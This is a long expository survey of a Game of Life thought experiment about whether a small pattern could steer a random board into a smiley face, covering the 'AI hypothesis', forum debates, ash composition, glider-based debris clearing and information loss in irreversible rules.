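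The dark parts of the face could be blocks packed one cell apart, a still life in which four of every nine cells are on. Solid areas of on cells would not work, because they would die of overcrowding at the next step. Ash is far sparser than the packed blocks, so the face would stand out even against a background of ash. A machine could therefore leave ash in the light parts, though it would still have to clear the areas where it places blocks.

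gwern thought that a good Life engineer could manage the task without much trouble. In gwern's plan, a constructor would draw the face by placing still lifes one by one, like pixels, and then wall it off. Oscar Cunningham objected that this assumes the random area is empty. Flint added that the face has to fill the whole board, and compared the task to building an AI in a single room on Earth and having it eventually rearrange the Milky Way.

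Another reader suggested starting from the finished face and computing backwards. Flint answered that, in our universe, the result would generally require us to reconfigure everything at once, but we can only act locally. On the Life board, it would specify the random cells as well as the ones we can choose.

### Symmetry, rivals and the success rate

The first version of the question did not specify how often the pattern had to succeed. Richard Kennaway showed that no pattern can succeed on every board. Suppose the random area is empty except for the far corner, which holds a copy of the designer's square rotated by 180 degrees. The whole board looks the same after a 180-degree rotation. Life's rule is the same in every direction, so every later board has this symmetry too. The board can therefore never become a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry.

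This objection wouldn't apply to a ring, which looks the same after a half turn, but Charlie Steiner's still would. Steiner imagined that the random area contains an agent just like the designer's, except that it is trying to make a frowny face, so the two agents can't both succeed.

Cunningham replied that the vast majority of boards contain no such enemy, so the designer should only have to succeed with high probability. Flint agreed and amended the question. In the main text, the pattern must now work for at least 99% of the possible random areas, but the appendix suggests 1%.

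Cunningham also gave a way to estimate how complex a rival could arise by chance. By the same reasoning as for orphans, a random board of A cells should contain any given pattern of n cells if n is less than log₂ A. For a board of 10⁶⁰ cells, the limit is about 199 cells, or roughly a 14-by-14 square, and no known computer in Life comes close to fitting in that space. Cunningham's own figure, a 20-by-20 square, is for a board of 10¹²⁰ cells.

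The larger a random board is, the more likely it is to contain an intelligent machine by chance. Flint noted that if such a machine fits into a billion cells, a random board of 2^1,000,000,000 cells should contain one. On a board that large, the designer's pattern would compete with many others. The control question therefore makes most sense for boards that are much larger than the designer's square but too small to produce intelligent rivals.

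Lowering the required success rate from 99% to 1% doesn't make an engineer's task much easier. Suppose a machine meets N dangers during the run, and each independently ruins it with a small probability q. It then succeeds with probability about e^(−qN), so qN can be at most about 0.01 for a 99% success rate and about 4.6 for a 1% rate. For the same N, q can be about 460 times as large, which is a small factor on a board of 10⁶⁰ cells. A population of machines that replaced its losses could do far better under either standard.

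Because the designer cannot control most boards, Flint also dropped the requirement for an exact match and asked only for a close resemblance to a simple target. Flint acknowledged that all the numbers might need to be larger because machines in Life take up so much room.

### The AI hypothesis

One way to answer the control question would be to build an AI in the corner that gathers information with sensors, forms hypotheses about the rest of the board and acts to produce the face. It would also have to withstand gliders and spread across the board. To spread in Life, it would have to rebuild itself in new places while it continues to sense and think. Flint considers it unclear whether this is possible.

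The AI hypothesis holds that any pattern that gains control of a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action that we would recognize as AI-like. Flint intends this to apply to our own physics too. The hypothesis covers only patterns that can arrange matter into an arbitrary simple shape, which excludes things like exploding stars that affect a huge region without that ability.

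Few things have enough influence to steer a large random board. A glider gun does not determine the fate of the whole board, just as a chair does not reshape the universe. In Life, a single stray cell can quickly change how a pattern develops, and the designer does not know where the stray cells will be. This suggests that a pattern able to steer the board must detect what is around it and respond.

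Flint suggests that if the hypothesis is true, one could define AI by influence instead of intelligence, as a pattern that starts small but whose initial configuration significantly influences the eventual shape of a much larger region. Researchers usually measure intelligence by the actions an agent produces in response to its observations, but a pattern in Life has no fixed channels for either. Rohin Shah, who summarized the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, liked that a designer in Life has to work out what the inputs and outputs would be.

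Flint says that influence is well defined for any pattern, even if hard to predict, but this is true only after someone has chosen the targets, the measure of closeness, the probabilities of the surroundings and the required success rate. The definition also needs the condition about arbitrary shapes, because in a chaotic world moving one particle might eventually change the weather everywhere without letting anyone choose the weather. With that condition, influence is close to robustness combined with retargetability, except that the change to the corner need not be small.

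### Would a fixed routine be enough?

Several readers thought that a pattern might succeed without being an AI. The commenter itaibn0 argued that a large soup should settle into debris that is statistically the same everywhere. If a machine can clear this debris in a controlled way, one strategy will work across the whole board, and the designer can build it into the starting pattern. Making the machine intelligent won't help if the debris can't be controlled.

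In itaibn0's distinction, inner intelligence is what an object has as an agent, shown by how it behaves in new situations, and outer intelligence is the ingenuity that went into designing it. A solution to the control question might need a lot of outer intelligence but very little inner intelligence. The AI hypothesis is about the pattern's inner intelligence, so a solution that was a simple machine, however brilliantly designed, would count against it.

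Drawing the face takes little computation. Donald Hobson imagined a moving wall that destroys almost anything in its path, followed by crude self-copying machines that track their positions and switch on or off to form the picture. Each position is two numbers of about 100 binary digits each. A machine at column x and row y is part of the face's outline if (x − a)² + (y − b)² lies between two fixed values, where (a, b) is the centre. The eyes and mouth need only a few more such tests.

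Lionel Levine compared the task to drawing a smiley face on the tape of a Turing machine. A short program can do this whatever symbols are already on the tape, because it writes over them. It needs only a counter and a formula to control a region far larger than itself. If a tape counts as a world with its own physics, the AI hypothesis is false there. The hypothesis can still be true of Life, where the old contents can change before they are overwritten. Levine nevertheless expected that an "infectious Turing machine" could do the job in Life without being an AI.

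The commenter Gurkenglas proposed a more detailed plan, which depends on a wall that protects everything on one side from anything on the other:

1. Surround the designer's area with the wall, leaving a gate that can open and close.
2. Wait 10⁴⁰ steps for the random area to settle.
3. Send out ships that cover everything in gliders. This stirs up the debris for a while but should leave less variety when it settles again.
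4. Repeat the sweep 10¹⁰ times, with 10⁴⁰ steps between sweeps.
5. Use sensors to identify the few kinds of object that remain, dismantle each one and draw the face.

The wait takes 10⁵⁰ steps, far fewer than the 10⁶⁰ available. Gurkenglas compared the whole machine to the AI in an ordinary computer game, "a bundle of programmed responses".

Flint found the plan plausible, but parts of it are in doubt. In *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, an earlier discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter wrote that nobody seems to have made an impermeable wall in Life and that one is probably impossible. Salo and Törmä's kynnös ring shields its contents only until something breaks it, and no machine can rebuild it. The repeated sweeps may not help either, since the boards that Creutz bombarded with gliders kept producing new avalanches. Cunningham added that a sensor that collides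 with something unexpected will create more debris to clear up.

The best support for the AI hypothesis comes from considering how such a sensor would work. In *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, one commenter describes a machine that sends out a probe and waits for an echo. It then calculates the probability of every object the probe could have hit, and of everything the collision could have turned that object into. It uses these estimates to choose another probe, and repeats the process until it knows enough to clear the object and the extra debris. This machine perceives, infers and acts, so it is hard to deny that it resembles an AI.

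itaibn0's argument leaves out the possibility that the debris can be controlled, but only by a machine that identifies each piece.

A short list of responses could handle nearly all the ash, because most 14-by-14 arrangements settle into the same few common objects. The list could not cover every case. There are about 10⁵⁹ possible arrangements, and the random area should initially contain about ten copies of each, but the corner has only 10⁴⁰ cells in which to store a list. If a rare object was harmless, the machine could leave it alone, since the face only has to be approximately right. Otherwise it could simulate different responses until it found one that worked. This search is a kind of cognition, but a programmer could write out the whole procedure in advance.

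Hobson pointed out that thinking would also be useless if the surroundings changed before an AI could finish reasoning about them. The AI could still reason about Life in general, but the designer could have done that beforehand. A machine in settled ash has as much time as it needs to think, so whether thinking is useful there depends on how much the ash varies.

*Life inside the game of life* reports a hobbyist's observation that slightly supports the case for simple machines. The hobbyist disturbed a breeder, a pattern that continually produces glider guns, and a chain reaction destroyed most of the guns. One survived, and its gliders eventually cleared a path through the debris in front of it. This suggested a self-copying machine that would shoot narrow paths through a random board and build at the far end of each. The gun cleared its path without sensing anything, but this was a single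 lucky case, and the debris came from a regular pattern rather than a random soup.

### Could every pattern fail?

The commenter JBlack expected that no pattern in the corner could withstand a random board, and the fragility of every known machine supports this view. If JBlack is right, Life provides no evidence about the AI hypothesis, because the hypothesis is only about patterns that succeed.

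Surviving inside the corner should be much easier than taking over the board. During the first million steps, damage can reach at most a million cells into a square 10²⁰ cells wide. A deep border of scattered blocks could absorb most later gliders, and fewer gliders should arrive as the soup settles. Expanding beyond the corner is harder, because every collision with the ash can send new debris back towards the machine.

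The answer also depends on how full the board is. Flint does not specify the probability that each cell starts on, and the estimates above assume it is one half. One commenter in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* cites William Poundstone's book *The Recursive Universe* for Conway's view that living patterns would emerge and evolve on huge random boards with a very low density, such as one on cell per billion. At that density, almost every on cell dies at once for lack of neighbours. After one step, only about one cell in 10²⁵ is on, so the surviving objects are typically trillions of cells apart. A constructor that works only in empty space could build a great deal before it met anything.

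On a board that starts half full, a successful machine might also have to compete with simpler patterns. A commenter in *Brief question about Conway’s Game of Life and AI* speculated that large, slow, intelligent structures could be robust, but added that simple expanding patterns, if they exist, might overwhelm them. If such a pattern could grow from a 14-by-14 seed and spread through debris, Flint's board should contain several copies of the seed from the start. Rivals would then be common after all, and the designer's machine would have to defeat them to draw its face.

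Dave Greene, who described the receiver that rebuilds itself, was more hopeful than JBlack. Greene cited experiments from October 2021 and wrote that a workable mechanism for clearing ash looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. The mechanism would not be foolproof, but it might be reliable enough for a very slow constructor to draw the face more than 99% of the time. Greene was describing a constructor rather than an AI, so success would support itaibn0's side of the argument. Nobody appears to have published a complete pattern that answers the control question, or a proof that no such pattern exists.

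These disagreements are about Life itself, so a working wall, a reliable way to clear ash or a proof of impossibility would settle many of them without anyone having to define intelligence.

### What should count as an AI?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that Flint's essay performs a "sleight of hand" by presenting the random surroundings as the reason the task is hard and an AI as the solution, when the same randomness makes a stable AI hard to build. He argued that anyone who could make an AI survive could probably make a much simpler machine that drew the face. Flint replied that the hard part of building an AI in Life is surely writing its software. Software is one difficulty, but Flint also says in the essay that flipping almost any on cell would stop a computer built in Life, and better software alone can't protect the cells it runs on.

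Ngo also pointed to trees and bacteria, which started small and have radically reshaped the Earth without anything recognizably like an AI's perception and cognition. Flint accepted the examples and saw no fundamental difference in kind between trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs. In his view, all of them can start small and eventually reshape large regions, while rocks, armchairs, microwave ovens, the Mars rover Opportunity and the self-driving cars of 2021 cannot. He thought trees and bacteria would have had more effect if planets were not so far apart and humans were not more powerful.

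Ngo answered that only some of these things are intelligent, and that Flint's use of "AI" would cause confusion. Flint had considered calling the idea the "life hypothesis" and replacing "AI-like" with "life-like", but worried that this would be vague or circular. Flint also argued that a robot that gathered resources and copied itself as effectively as a bacterium does would count as an AI at any mainstream robotics conference.

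The robot might well count as an artificial intelligence, but that doesn't establish the AI hypothesis. "Artificial" means that somebody built the robot, and "intelligent" is a claim about how it works, which is what Ngo was disputing. If "intelligent" covers anything that spreads and reshapes its surroundings, the hypothesis is nearly true by definition. If it requires flexible reasoning, bacteria are evidence that something can have great influence without it. They are not a complete counterexample, because nobody has shown that a bacterium could be altered to arrange a planet into whatever simple shape is chosen, as the condition about arbitrary shapes requires.

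Influence isn't necessary for intelligence either. Hobson observed that someone could build a very smart AI that did not want to affect the future much, and it would fail the influence test by choice. Mitchell Porter pointed out that an AI needs only stable circuits to exist, but it can't shape the world unless physics also allows observation and manipulation. Flint agreed that Life might prevent either observation or manipulation. A computer deep inside the designer's square could then still run an intelligent program, but it would not be an AI by the definition.

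Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thought the control question was too easy to require an AI, because the designer knows Life's rule and knows that the other cells are random. A real AI should also be able to learn the rule, or detect patterns in the initial conditions. Kosoy suggested replacing the uniformly random cells with cells drawn from something like the Solomonoff prior, which favours arrangements that short programs can generate. AIXI weights possible environments in a similar way.

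An embedded machine has some knowledge of its physics built in, since its parts only work under Life's rule. Under a different rule, its gliders and guns might fall apart before it learned anything. It is fairer to test the machine in unfamiliar surroundings. Under Kosoy's proposal, it might meet a repeating texture that never occurs in ash, and a routine designed for ash would probably fail there. A machine with more inner intelligence might discover how the texture behaves and find a way through it.

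The required success rate would matter much more in this version. An empty area has a very short description, so it could account for more than 1% of the total probability, depending on the programming language. An ordinary constructor that worked only in empty space might then pass the 1% test. To pass at 99%, the pattern would have to cope with a wide range of simple worlds. Kosoy's version therefore tests what most people mean by intelligence better than the original does. Flint wanted to study anything with great influence, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the pattern has to learn.

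### From Life to our own physics

Flint replied to itaibn0 that matter and energy are also spread roughly evenly through our universe, yet a small device that eventually rearranged it would seem to need something like an AI. If a much simpler pattern could do the equivalent in Life, Flint wanted to know what makes our universe different. If simple machines could do it here too, Flint would rather study them than AI.

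According to itaibn0, our universe is uniform only at the largest scales. At smaller scales it contains stars, planets, raindrops and many other structures, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with this variety. As far as anyone can simulate, a dense random board in Life has small pieces of debris and a uniform large-scale average, but no structure at scales in between. Even in our universe, itaibn0 expected that a machine could take control with less inner intelligence than a human has, provided that life is rare.

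Flint and itaibn0 also disagreed about what it would take to defeat intelligent rivals; itaibn0 suggested that the winner might be less intelligent than its opponents if its designer had already solved some hard military problems for it. Flint asked on what basis anyone could call the loser more intelligent. One basis is that the loser might be better at everything except fighting. For example, a designer might use an enormous search to find the one arrangement of gliders that breaks through a certain kind of wall, and a machine that carried this arrangement could win every battle while being worse than its opponents at everything else. Calling that machine less intelligent makes sense under a broad notion of intelligence, but Flint was interested in whatever wins.

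Another difference between Life and our world is that Life does not conserve energy, as Flint noted in reply to Gurkenglas, so a machine there can build without first collecting resources. On Earth, a spreading organism has to find food, and a machine would have to find fuel and raw materials. A routine that only cleared space and built might therefore be enough in Life but not here. Steiner objected that humans also depend on special surroundings with low entropy. Life's rule is not reversible, which affects whether anything similar applies there.

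In a later review of the essay, Flint wrote that its most important question was about the physical world, and that Life served to make the question concrete. The essay compares AI to a nuclear reactor, which works only because nuclear physics permits chain reactions. Whether a small object can steer a large region would likewise be a basic fact about a world's physics, so the answer for Life could differ from the answer for our universe.

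## Can the debris of a random board be cleared?

A machine that leaves the designer's corner of a dense random board has to build where ash already lies. Whether it can depends on how much ash there is, what the ash consists of, and what happens when something hits it.

### How a soup settles

Beer tracked the share of on cells on boards of 100 by 100 cells with joined edges, averaging 100,000 runs for each starting density. For starting densities from 0.15 to 0.6, the curves soon follow the same course. After an initial stretch that does depend on the start, the density falls as a power law,

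density ∝ t^(−0.36),

where t is the number of steps. To halve the density, the board has to run for almost seven times as long, since 2^(1/0.36) ≈ 6.9. The fall levels off at about 0.029.

Well outside this range of starting densities, the board goes blank. The changeovers are centred on densities of about 0.065 and 0.757. Crowded boards die because nearly every cell has too many on neighbours at the first step, and sparse boards die because few on cells have any on neighbours. On a much larger sparse board, though, some on cells would start close enough together to survive.

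Shintyakov (2008), in *Ash*, put the density of large fields of ash at 0.027982, again almost regardless of the start. Small areas settle fast. *The Maximal Lifespan of Patterns in Conway's Game of Life* reports a median settling time of 164 steps and a maximum of 2,092 across 175,000 random starts on a 20-by-20 board with joined edges. A large board takes longer because activity can drift back into a settled area, but the 10⁶⁰ steps in the control question should leave ample time.

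### What ash consists of

Achim Flammenkamp published an early table of the objects in ash and their frequencies. Nathaniel Johnston organized a larger count between 2009 and 2011, in which volunteers ran at least 6.4 billion soups. Each was a half-full square of 20 by 20 cells on an otherwise empty plane. LifeWiki's *The Online Life-Like CA Soup Search* gives the totals for the 174.6 billion objects they left:

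| Object | On cells | Share of still lifes and oscillators |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 4 | 33.8% |
| Blinker | 3 | 31.4% |
| Beehive | 6 | 18.0% |
| Loaf | 7 | 5.4% |
| Boat | 5 | 5.0% |
| Ship | 6 | 3.3% |
| Tub | 4 | 1.1% |
| Pond | 8 | 1.0% |

These eight make up 98.9% of the still lifes and oscillators. Each soup also emitted an average of two or three gliders, which escaped because the plane around it was empty.

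An average object in this census has about 4.4 on cells. If ash on a large board has the same mixture of objects, a density of 0.029 means about one object for every 150 cells. If objects lay independently of one another, the largest empty square in the ash of a 10⁶⁰-cell board would be only about 144 cells wide. Real ash is clumpier and has larger gaps, but a gap would have to be about 900 times as wide as that square to hold one of Goucher's metacells, even at the smaller of his two planned sizes.

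The remaining 1.1% includes many kinds of object. By March 2025, Goucher's online census, Catagolue, had counted almost 7 quadrillion objects from 319 trillion soups of 16 by 16 cells. Catagolue (2025) lists 542,283 distinct types among them. The number of soups had reached 587 trillion by June 2026, according to LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Stats*.

Even these counts omit objects that a 10⁶⁰-cell board could contain. According to LifeWiki's *Natural*, Gosper's glider gun had never appeared in a soup without built-in symmetry by March 2025. But the board's ash would contain nearly 10⁵⁸ objects, so a kind too rare to appear in any census could still occur there in enormous numbers. In the discussion of Flint's essay, Oscar Cunningham expected that most guns in ash would be wrecked by the chaos they caused, and that the streams from the rest would eventually run into an eater. A machine that removed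 the eater would then have a stream of gliders coming towards it.

### What chance supplies

Cunningham's limit on the patterns that arise by chance is a special case of a simple formula. Suppose each cell starts on with probability p. A pattern that needs k particular cells on and m particular cells off should appear about

A pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ

times on a board of A cells. When p is one half, on and off cells count equally, and the formula becomes A/2ⁿ for a pattern of n = k + m cells. Setting this equal to one gives Cunningham's limit, n = log₂ A, or about 199 cells on a board of 10⁶⁰. Doubling the size of the pattern means squaring the number of cells on the board.

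*Winning Ways* predicts living patterns on any random board that is large enough. If these had to appear fully formed as large machines, the board would have to be far bigger than 10⁶⁰ cells. A living pattern could also grow from a much smaller seed, as the R-pentomino grows from five cells into a wide scatter of debris. But a seed has little room to grow on a half-full board. An empty square is as unlikely as any other specific pattern of the same size, so the largest one on a 10⁶⁰-cell board is only about 14 cells wide at the start, and the surrounding soup would reach a seed inside it within a few steps.

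A sparse random board contains much less machinery by chance than a half-full one, but far more empty space. If one cell in a billion starts on, each on cell in a pattern makes that pattern a billion times rarer, while off cells barely affect its frequency. A 10⁶⁰-cell board should then contain about a million copies of any given compact six-cell pattern, but has only about one chance in a thousand of containing a given seven-cell one. The largest empty square is about 370,000 cells wide even before the isolated cells die.

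Nick Gotts, a Life enthusiast, studied what happens next on such boards. According to LifeWiki's *Nick Gotts*, he showed how construction processes organize themselves and lead to coherent structures. Three on cells in an L become a block, and three in a row are a blinker, so if one cell in a billion is on, the board should have at least 6 × 10³³ blocks and blinkers. It should also start with about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ gliders. A glider would travel up to about 10²⁵ cells before it hit a block or blinker, which is a small fraction of the board's width of 10³⁰. Some collisions leave new objects for later gliders to hit, and some send out more gliders.

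Gotts also built a 26-cell pattern whose population grows as the square of time. It was once the smallest known pattern with that growth rate. An infinite random board contains infinitely many copies in its starting state, but if one cell in a billion is on, we should expect only about one copy per 10²³⁴ cells.

Rich Schroeppel had a more specific idea of how a replicator might arise. *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life* recounts that he showed that chains of collisions would eventually produce arbitrarily long trains of gliders, all travelling in the same direction. He conjectured that one such train, aimed at a single distant block, would be a replicator. The gliders would encode the instructions and construction would start at the block, so no large machine would have to form first. This supports the prediction in *Winning Ways* better than the size of the board alone, but it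 remains a conjecture. A long train with every glider on the right diagonal would be extremely rare, and its copies would still have to deal with whatever they ran into.

### Cutting a path with gliders

The hobbyist itaibn0, whose surviving glider gun cleared its own way through debris, later argued in the discussion of Flint's essay that a fixed routine might be enough. In 2014 and early 2015, itaibn0 tested whether gliders could clear debris reliably. *Life inside the game of life* describes a first trial in which gliders were fired one at a time into settled ash, each after the debris from the last had come to rest. Twice the debris spread back to the firing point, but the gliders eventually opened a lane about 460 cells long.

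In later trials, a script filled a long diagonal strip at random, let it settle and then fired gliders along it at a fixed interval. With gliders 200 steps apart, the lane grew by one cell for roughly every 20 gliders. Some lanes reached 10,000 cells, which at that rate takes 200,000 gliders and 40 million steps. An interval of 1,000 steps also seemed to work, but intervals of 100 and 30 did not. A lane's length could rise or fall by hundreds of cells by chance, and itaibn0 ran no statistical tests.

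The rate shows that much of the work is cleaning up after earlier shots. A glider can hit a block along any of 12 diagonals. If other objects are as easy to hit, a lane through ash with one object per 150 cells meets an obstacle every 12 or 13 cells. On that assumption, itaibn0 was using about 250 gliders for each obstacle originally in the way.

Dave Greene had advised odd intervals, because gliders that arrive at a slow, even interval often build a crystal, a regular growth that creeps back towards the gun. The trials suggested that even intervals worked better. Crystals did form, but they kept breaking up again, and itaibn0 suspected that this somehow helped. At odd intervals, the gliders sometimes advanced a few thousand cells before the lane closed.

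Objects that absorb gliders were a worse obstacle than expected. Using Flammenkamp's frequencies, itaibn0 had calculated that a lane should run for 2.6 million cells before it met an eater in the right position to block it. In the trials, lanes were blocked far sooner, because other objects can absorb gliders too. The most troublesome was the beacon, an oscillator made of two blocks that meet at a corner. It is more than four times as common as the eater in Johnston's census, and it can absorb any stream of gliders with a fixed interval, though an irregular stream should destroy it.

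To build at the far end, a machine needs more than a single lane. Greene pointed out that pairs of gliders on two nearby lanes are enough for universal construction, so the path need not be very wide. At first, itaibn0 thought that firing 1,000 gliders along one lane, then 1,000 along the next, and repeating this would widen the path. According to a January 2015 correction, the method failed in further trials.

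Cunningham later tried a wider stream of gliders, fired slowly along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more ash than it made, but the ash grew. The commenter JenniferRM, who had done the same experiment with glider guns, recognized the result from Cunningham's phrase "stalagmite of ash".

The 12 ways a glider can hit a lone block help to explain this. Taken together, ten of them turn ten blocks into ten objects (two blocks and eight beehives). Each of the other two produces the seven-cell pattern that spreads, which leaves about a dozen objects if nothing interferes. A glider that hits a lone block at random therefore leaves, on average, nearly three objects where there was one.

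A narrow lane can still open because debris thrown to the side doesn't block it. With gliders in twenty lanes, much of that debris probably lands in front of another glider. If this explanation is right, firing more gliders at random won't widen a path, and a cleaner will need either a better projectile or a way to aim.

Greene's more hopeful assessment came after the October 2021 experiments, although Greene cautioned that the technology "isn't entirely proven yet". People were still searching for better projectiles in the summer of 2026. In the forum thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, a member reports that PK22 had been looking for groups of larger spaceships that could clear ash, since single lightweight spaceships had failed to open paths in itaibn0's trials. PK22 found that a block can absorb a lightweight and a middleweight spaceship arriving together. Several members soon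 used this reaction to build oscillators, but it is a problem for clearing ash. A third of the still lifes and oscillators in ash are blocks, and one in the wrong position would stop that pair every time. Nobody appears to have published a cleaner that reliably opens an area large enough to build in.

### Why probing is difficult

The main objection to clearing ash by sensing it is that a machine must find out what is in front of it before it can aim, and in Life that means hitting the object with something. Even the glider, the smallest spaceship, has more on cells than a block, so the object is usually gone, moved or changed by the time any information returns. The collision can also set off a spreading reaction that sends gliders back at the machine.

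The returning gliders can carry some information. If a glider comes back along the lane, which itaibn0 called a ping, its delay shows how far the lane extends. If many shots produce no ping, the stream has probably run into an eater or a crystal. But "almost-pings", which come back slightly off the lane, were among the most dangerous events in the trials because they hit the sides of the lane and filled in parts that were already clear. Pings also can't reveal the most common object, the block, because, as Greene noted, no collision between a single glider and a lone block sends out a glider.

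Even a much smaller disturbance often makes ash more complicated. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas modelled what happens to the nine most common objects (the eight in the table and the glider) under repeated single-cell flips, letting the pattern settle after each one. An object may change into another of the nine several times, but eventually it either vanishes or becomes a pattern outside the nine. In the long run, about 36% of these final changes are to empty space and 64% are to other patterns. The 64% overstates the danger because it includes mild outcomes such as a block and a departing glider. The block is unusually safe, since a flip never turns it into anything larger than a beehive.

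The objection is strongest against a machine that has to identify each object before acting. It is weaker against a process such as itaibn0's stream, which opened long lanes without identifying anything. A machine that checks only whether a place is empty falls between the two.

Greene outlined one in January 2009, in a reply to Shintyakov, and developed it further in the thread with itaibn0. It reverses the usual logic of an echo, because the signal comes back when nothing is there:

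1. The machine opens a lane and pushes a block along it to serve as a base for construction at the far end.
2. Beside one cell of the area to be cleared, it sets off a reaction that, in empty space, makes a brief spark and sends back a glider.
3. If the glider returns on time, the machine tests the next cell.
4. If it doesn't return, the spark has hit something. The machine reopens the lane and starts again from the first cell.
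5. Once every cell has passed in a single sweep, the machine builds.

The spark is also used to clear debris, ideally by destroying the common objects or at least reducing them. A rarer object might explode, but the explosion would mostly leave common objects, which the next sweep could handle. An object that absorbed the spark unharmed would trap the machine in a loop, so Greene proposed switching to a different test reaction after repeated failures.

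Some arrangements of debris would send back a glider that looked like the all-clear, and the machine would then build on top of them. A more basic problem is that nobody has found a suitable spark. Greene said that a known object in a known position is easy to destroy, but that a single reaction that works on blinkers in both phases and on boats, blocks and beehives in every orientation was "a matter of wild speculation". He thought explosions would very likely keep forcing the machine to start over.

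### How reliable would a cleaner have to be?

Any cleaner is unreliable, but Greene argued that it only has to succeed more often than it fails. Suppose that each time a machine tries to clear a site and copy itself, it either succeeds, with probability q, or is destroyed. One machine becomes two with probability q and none with probability 1 − q, so the population grows on average if q is more than one half.

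A line descended from one machine can still die out by bad luck. If x is the probability that it does, then

x = (1 − q) + qx²,

because after a success both machines' lines have to die out. For q above one half, the relevant solution is x = (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.6, a single line dies out two times in three, but twelve independent lines would all die out less than 1% of the time. The designer's square has room for far more than twelve machines, so a cleaner that often fails could in principle still meet Flint's 99% standard for surviving and spreading.

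The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but they would not be, because a machine that blows up scatters debris and gliders over its neighbours. The neighbours might be able to clear up the wreck, but each wreck makes their next attempt harder. The population also cannot keep doubling, because only machines at the edge of the cleared area have fresh ash to expand into.

A success rate of one half per copy also requires a large machine to handle individual objects very reliably. At Goucher's smaller planned size, a metacell covers 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) cells, and a site of that size would hold about 115 million objects. To clear it more than half the time, a machine could have a fatal accident with no more than about six objects in a billion. The rarest object in Johnston's table of 154 still lifes and oscillators makes up about 16 in a billion, so a typical site would contain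 about two of them. The cleaner would have to survive meeting every kind of object in that table, and many rarer ones. Greene expected a replicator with a cleaner attached to be much larger than an ordinary one, which would make the requirement even stricter.

Small sites are far easier to clear. A square of 100 by 100 cells holds about 67 objects. In just under half of such squares, every object is one of the eight most common kinds, so a cleaner would need to handle only those. This favours another of itaibn0's suggestions, to spread the machine along narrow paths instead of clearing one large area, and to put a simple logic gate wherever two paths cross. Each site would then only need to fit one gate. However, the machine would have to keep all its paths open, and itaibn0 recognized that the design made copying harder.

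Greene also thought that clearing was much more likely to work in the ash of a sparse soup. With fewer objects per site, a cleaner could make more mistakes per object and still succeed more than half the time. On a board with one live cell per billion, most sites of 17 billion cells would be empty once the isolated cells had died.

Another contributor to the thread questioned whether a replicator should clear its surroundings at all. The contributor wrote that living things exploit the uneven structure of their non-living environment rather than copying themselves into empty or uniform space. Life machines already do this in prepared settings, where a slow salvo turns an existing block into something else. In random ash, a machine would have to detect a useful block before building from it, and the usual way to detect a block is to hit it with a glider.

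## Does it matter that Life destroys information?

Half of the ways a glider can hit a block leave nothing behind. Any method of clearing ash relies on collisions like these, which remove objects along with every trace of where they were. Our own physics doesn't seem to allow this. As far as anyone knows, its basic laws are reversible, so the exact state of a closed system fixes its past as well as its future, and a machine that tidies one place has to move the disorder somewhere else.

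### Boards that share a future

Four different Life boards are all empty at the next step: an empty board, one with a single on cell, one with two on cells side by side, and one with two on cells that touch at a corner. Nobody can tell from the resulting empty board which of them came before it. If every cell instead copied its left-hand neighbour, the rule would do nothing interesting, but the four boards would stay different, and shifting the pattern back would recover the earlier board.

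The second rule gives a reversible automaton, in which every board has exactly one predecessor. *Demystifying the Second Law of Thermodynamics* expresses this condition for any system with finitely many states by requiring the rule to be a bijection, a one-to-one matching of states with their successors. Such a rule only permutes the states, so if a board could be in any of N states now, there will still be exactly N states it could be in after a million steps.

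Entropy measures how much there is to know about such a board. Alex Altair's *Introduction to abstract entropy* defines it as the number of bits needed to single out one state from a set, which is log₂ N for N equally likely states. A scrambled Rubik's Cube has about 65 bits of entropy, but a cube known to be one quarter turn from solved has only log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits, because it can be in only 12 states.

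Life loses entropy quickly. A board of 10,000 cells set by fair coin tosses starts with 10,000 bits of entropy. After one step, each cell is on with probability 140/512, or about 0.27, because 140 of the 512 possible three-by-three blocks produce an on cell at the centre. Each cell then carries at most 0.85 bits, so the board loses more than 1,500 bits in a single step, whereas a reversible rule would have kept all 10,000.

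### Paying for order

Two cells are enough to show a drawback of reversibility. Suppose a machine has to turn a target cell on without knowing its current state, and has a spare cell that is off.

| Target and spare before | After, if the rule can merge states | After, if the rule is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| off, off | on, off | on, off |
| on, off | on, off | on, on |

Both rules turn the target on, but the reversible rule also moves the information about the target's previous state into the spare cell. If the spare cell's initial state had been unknown, the two cells could have started in any of four states. A reversible rule would have to turn these into four different results, so it couldn't guarantee that the target ended up on. The machine therefore needs a blank spare cell, which it uses up.

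Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Measuring Optimization Power* with a switch that decides whether the world is saved. Forcing the switch into the right position requires getting rid of one bit of entropy, for instance by radiating a photon that nobody cares about. On this view, optimizing means moving entropy out of the things one cares about and into the things one doesn't, so someone who cared equally about everything could not optimize.

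Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), distinguishes three ways for an agent to put part of a reversible world in order. It can release waste heat into its surroundings. It can measure the system and keep the disorder as a record in its own memory, like Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper that sorts gas molecules to one side of a box. Or it can use information it already holds about the system to erase the matching disorder. The third method avoids adding disorder elsewhere only at the moment of use, because the agent had to acquire the information earlier.

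These accounts describe entropy with probabilities, yet a Life run starts from one definite board. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) uses a form of entropy defined for individual states, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces the state, and proves a form of the second law of thermodynamics for it. Such a law should hold in a reversible automaton because a short program, given the final board and the number of steps, can run the rule backwards and print the starting board. The final board therefore can't be much simpler than the first, even after 10⁶⁰ steps, since that number takes only about 200 bits to write down. In Life, which isn't reversible, a board that needs a very long description can become empty.

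Some of Life's most familiar objects, such as the eater, depend on this loss of information. A board containing only an eater is its own predecessor, because the eater is a still life. Another predecessor is the board on which the last remnant of a glider is about to die beside the restored eater. Under a reversible rule, no board has more than one predecessor, so a still life's only predecessor is itself and no other board can settle into it.

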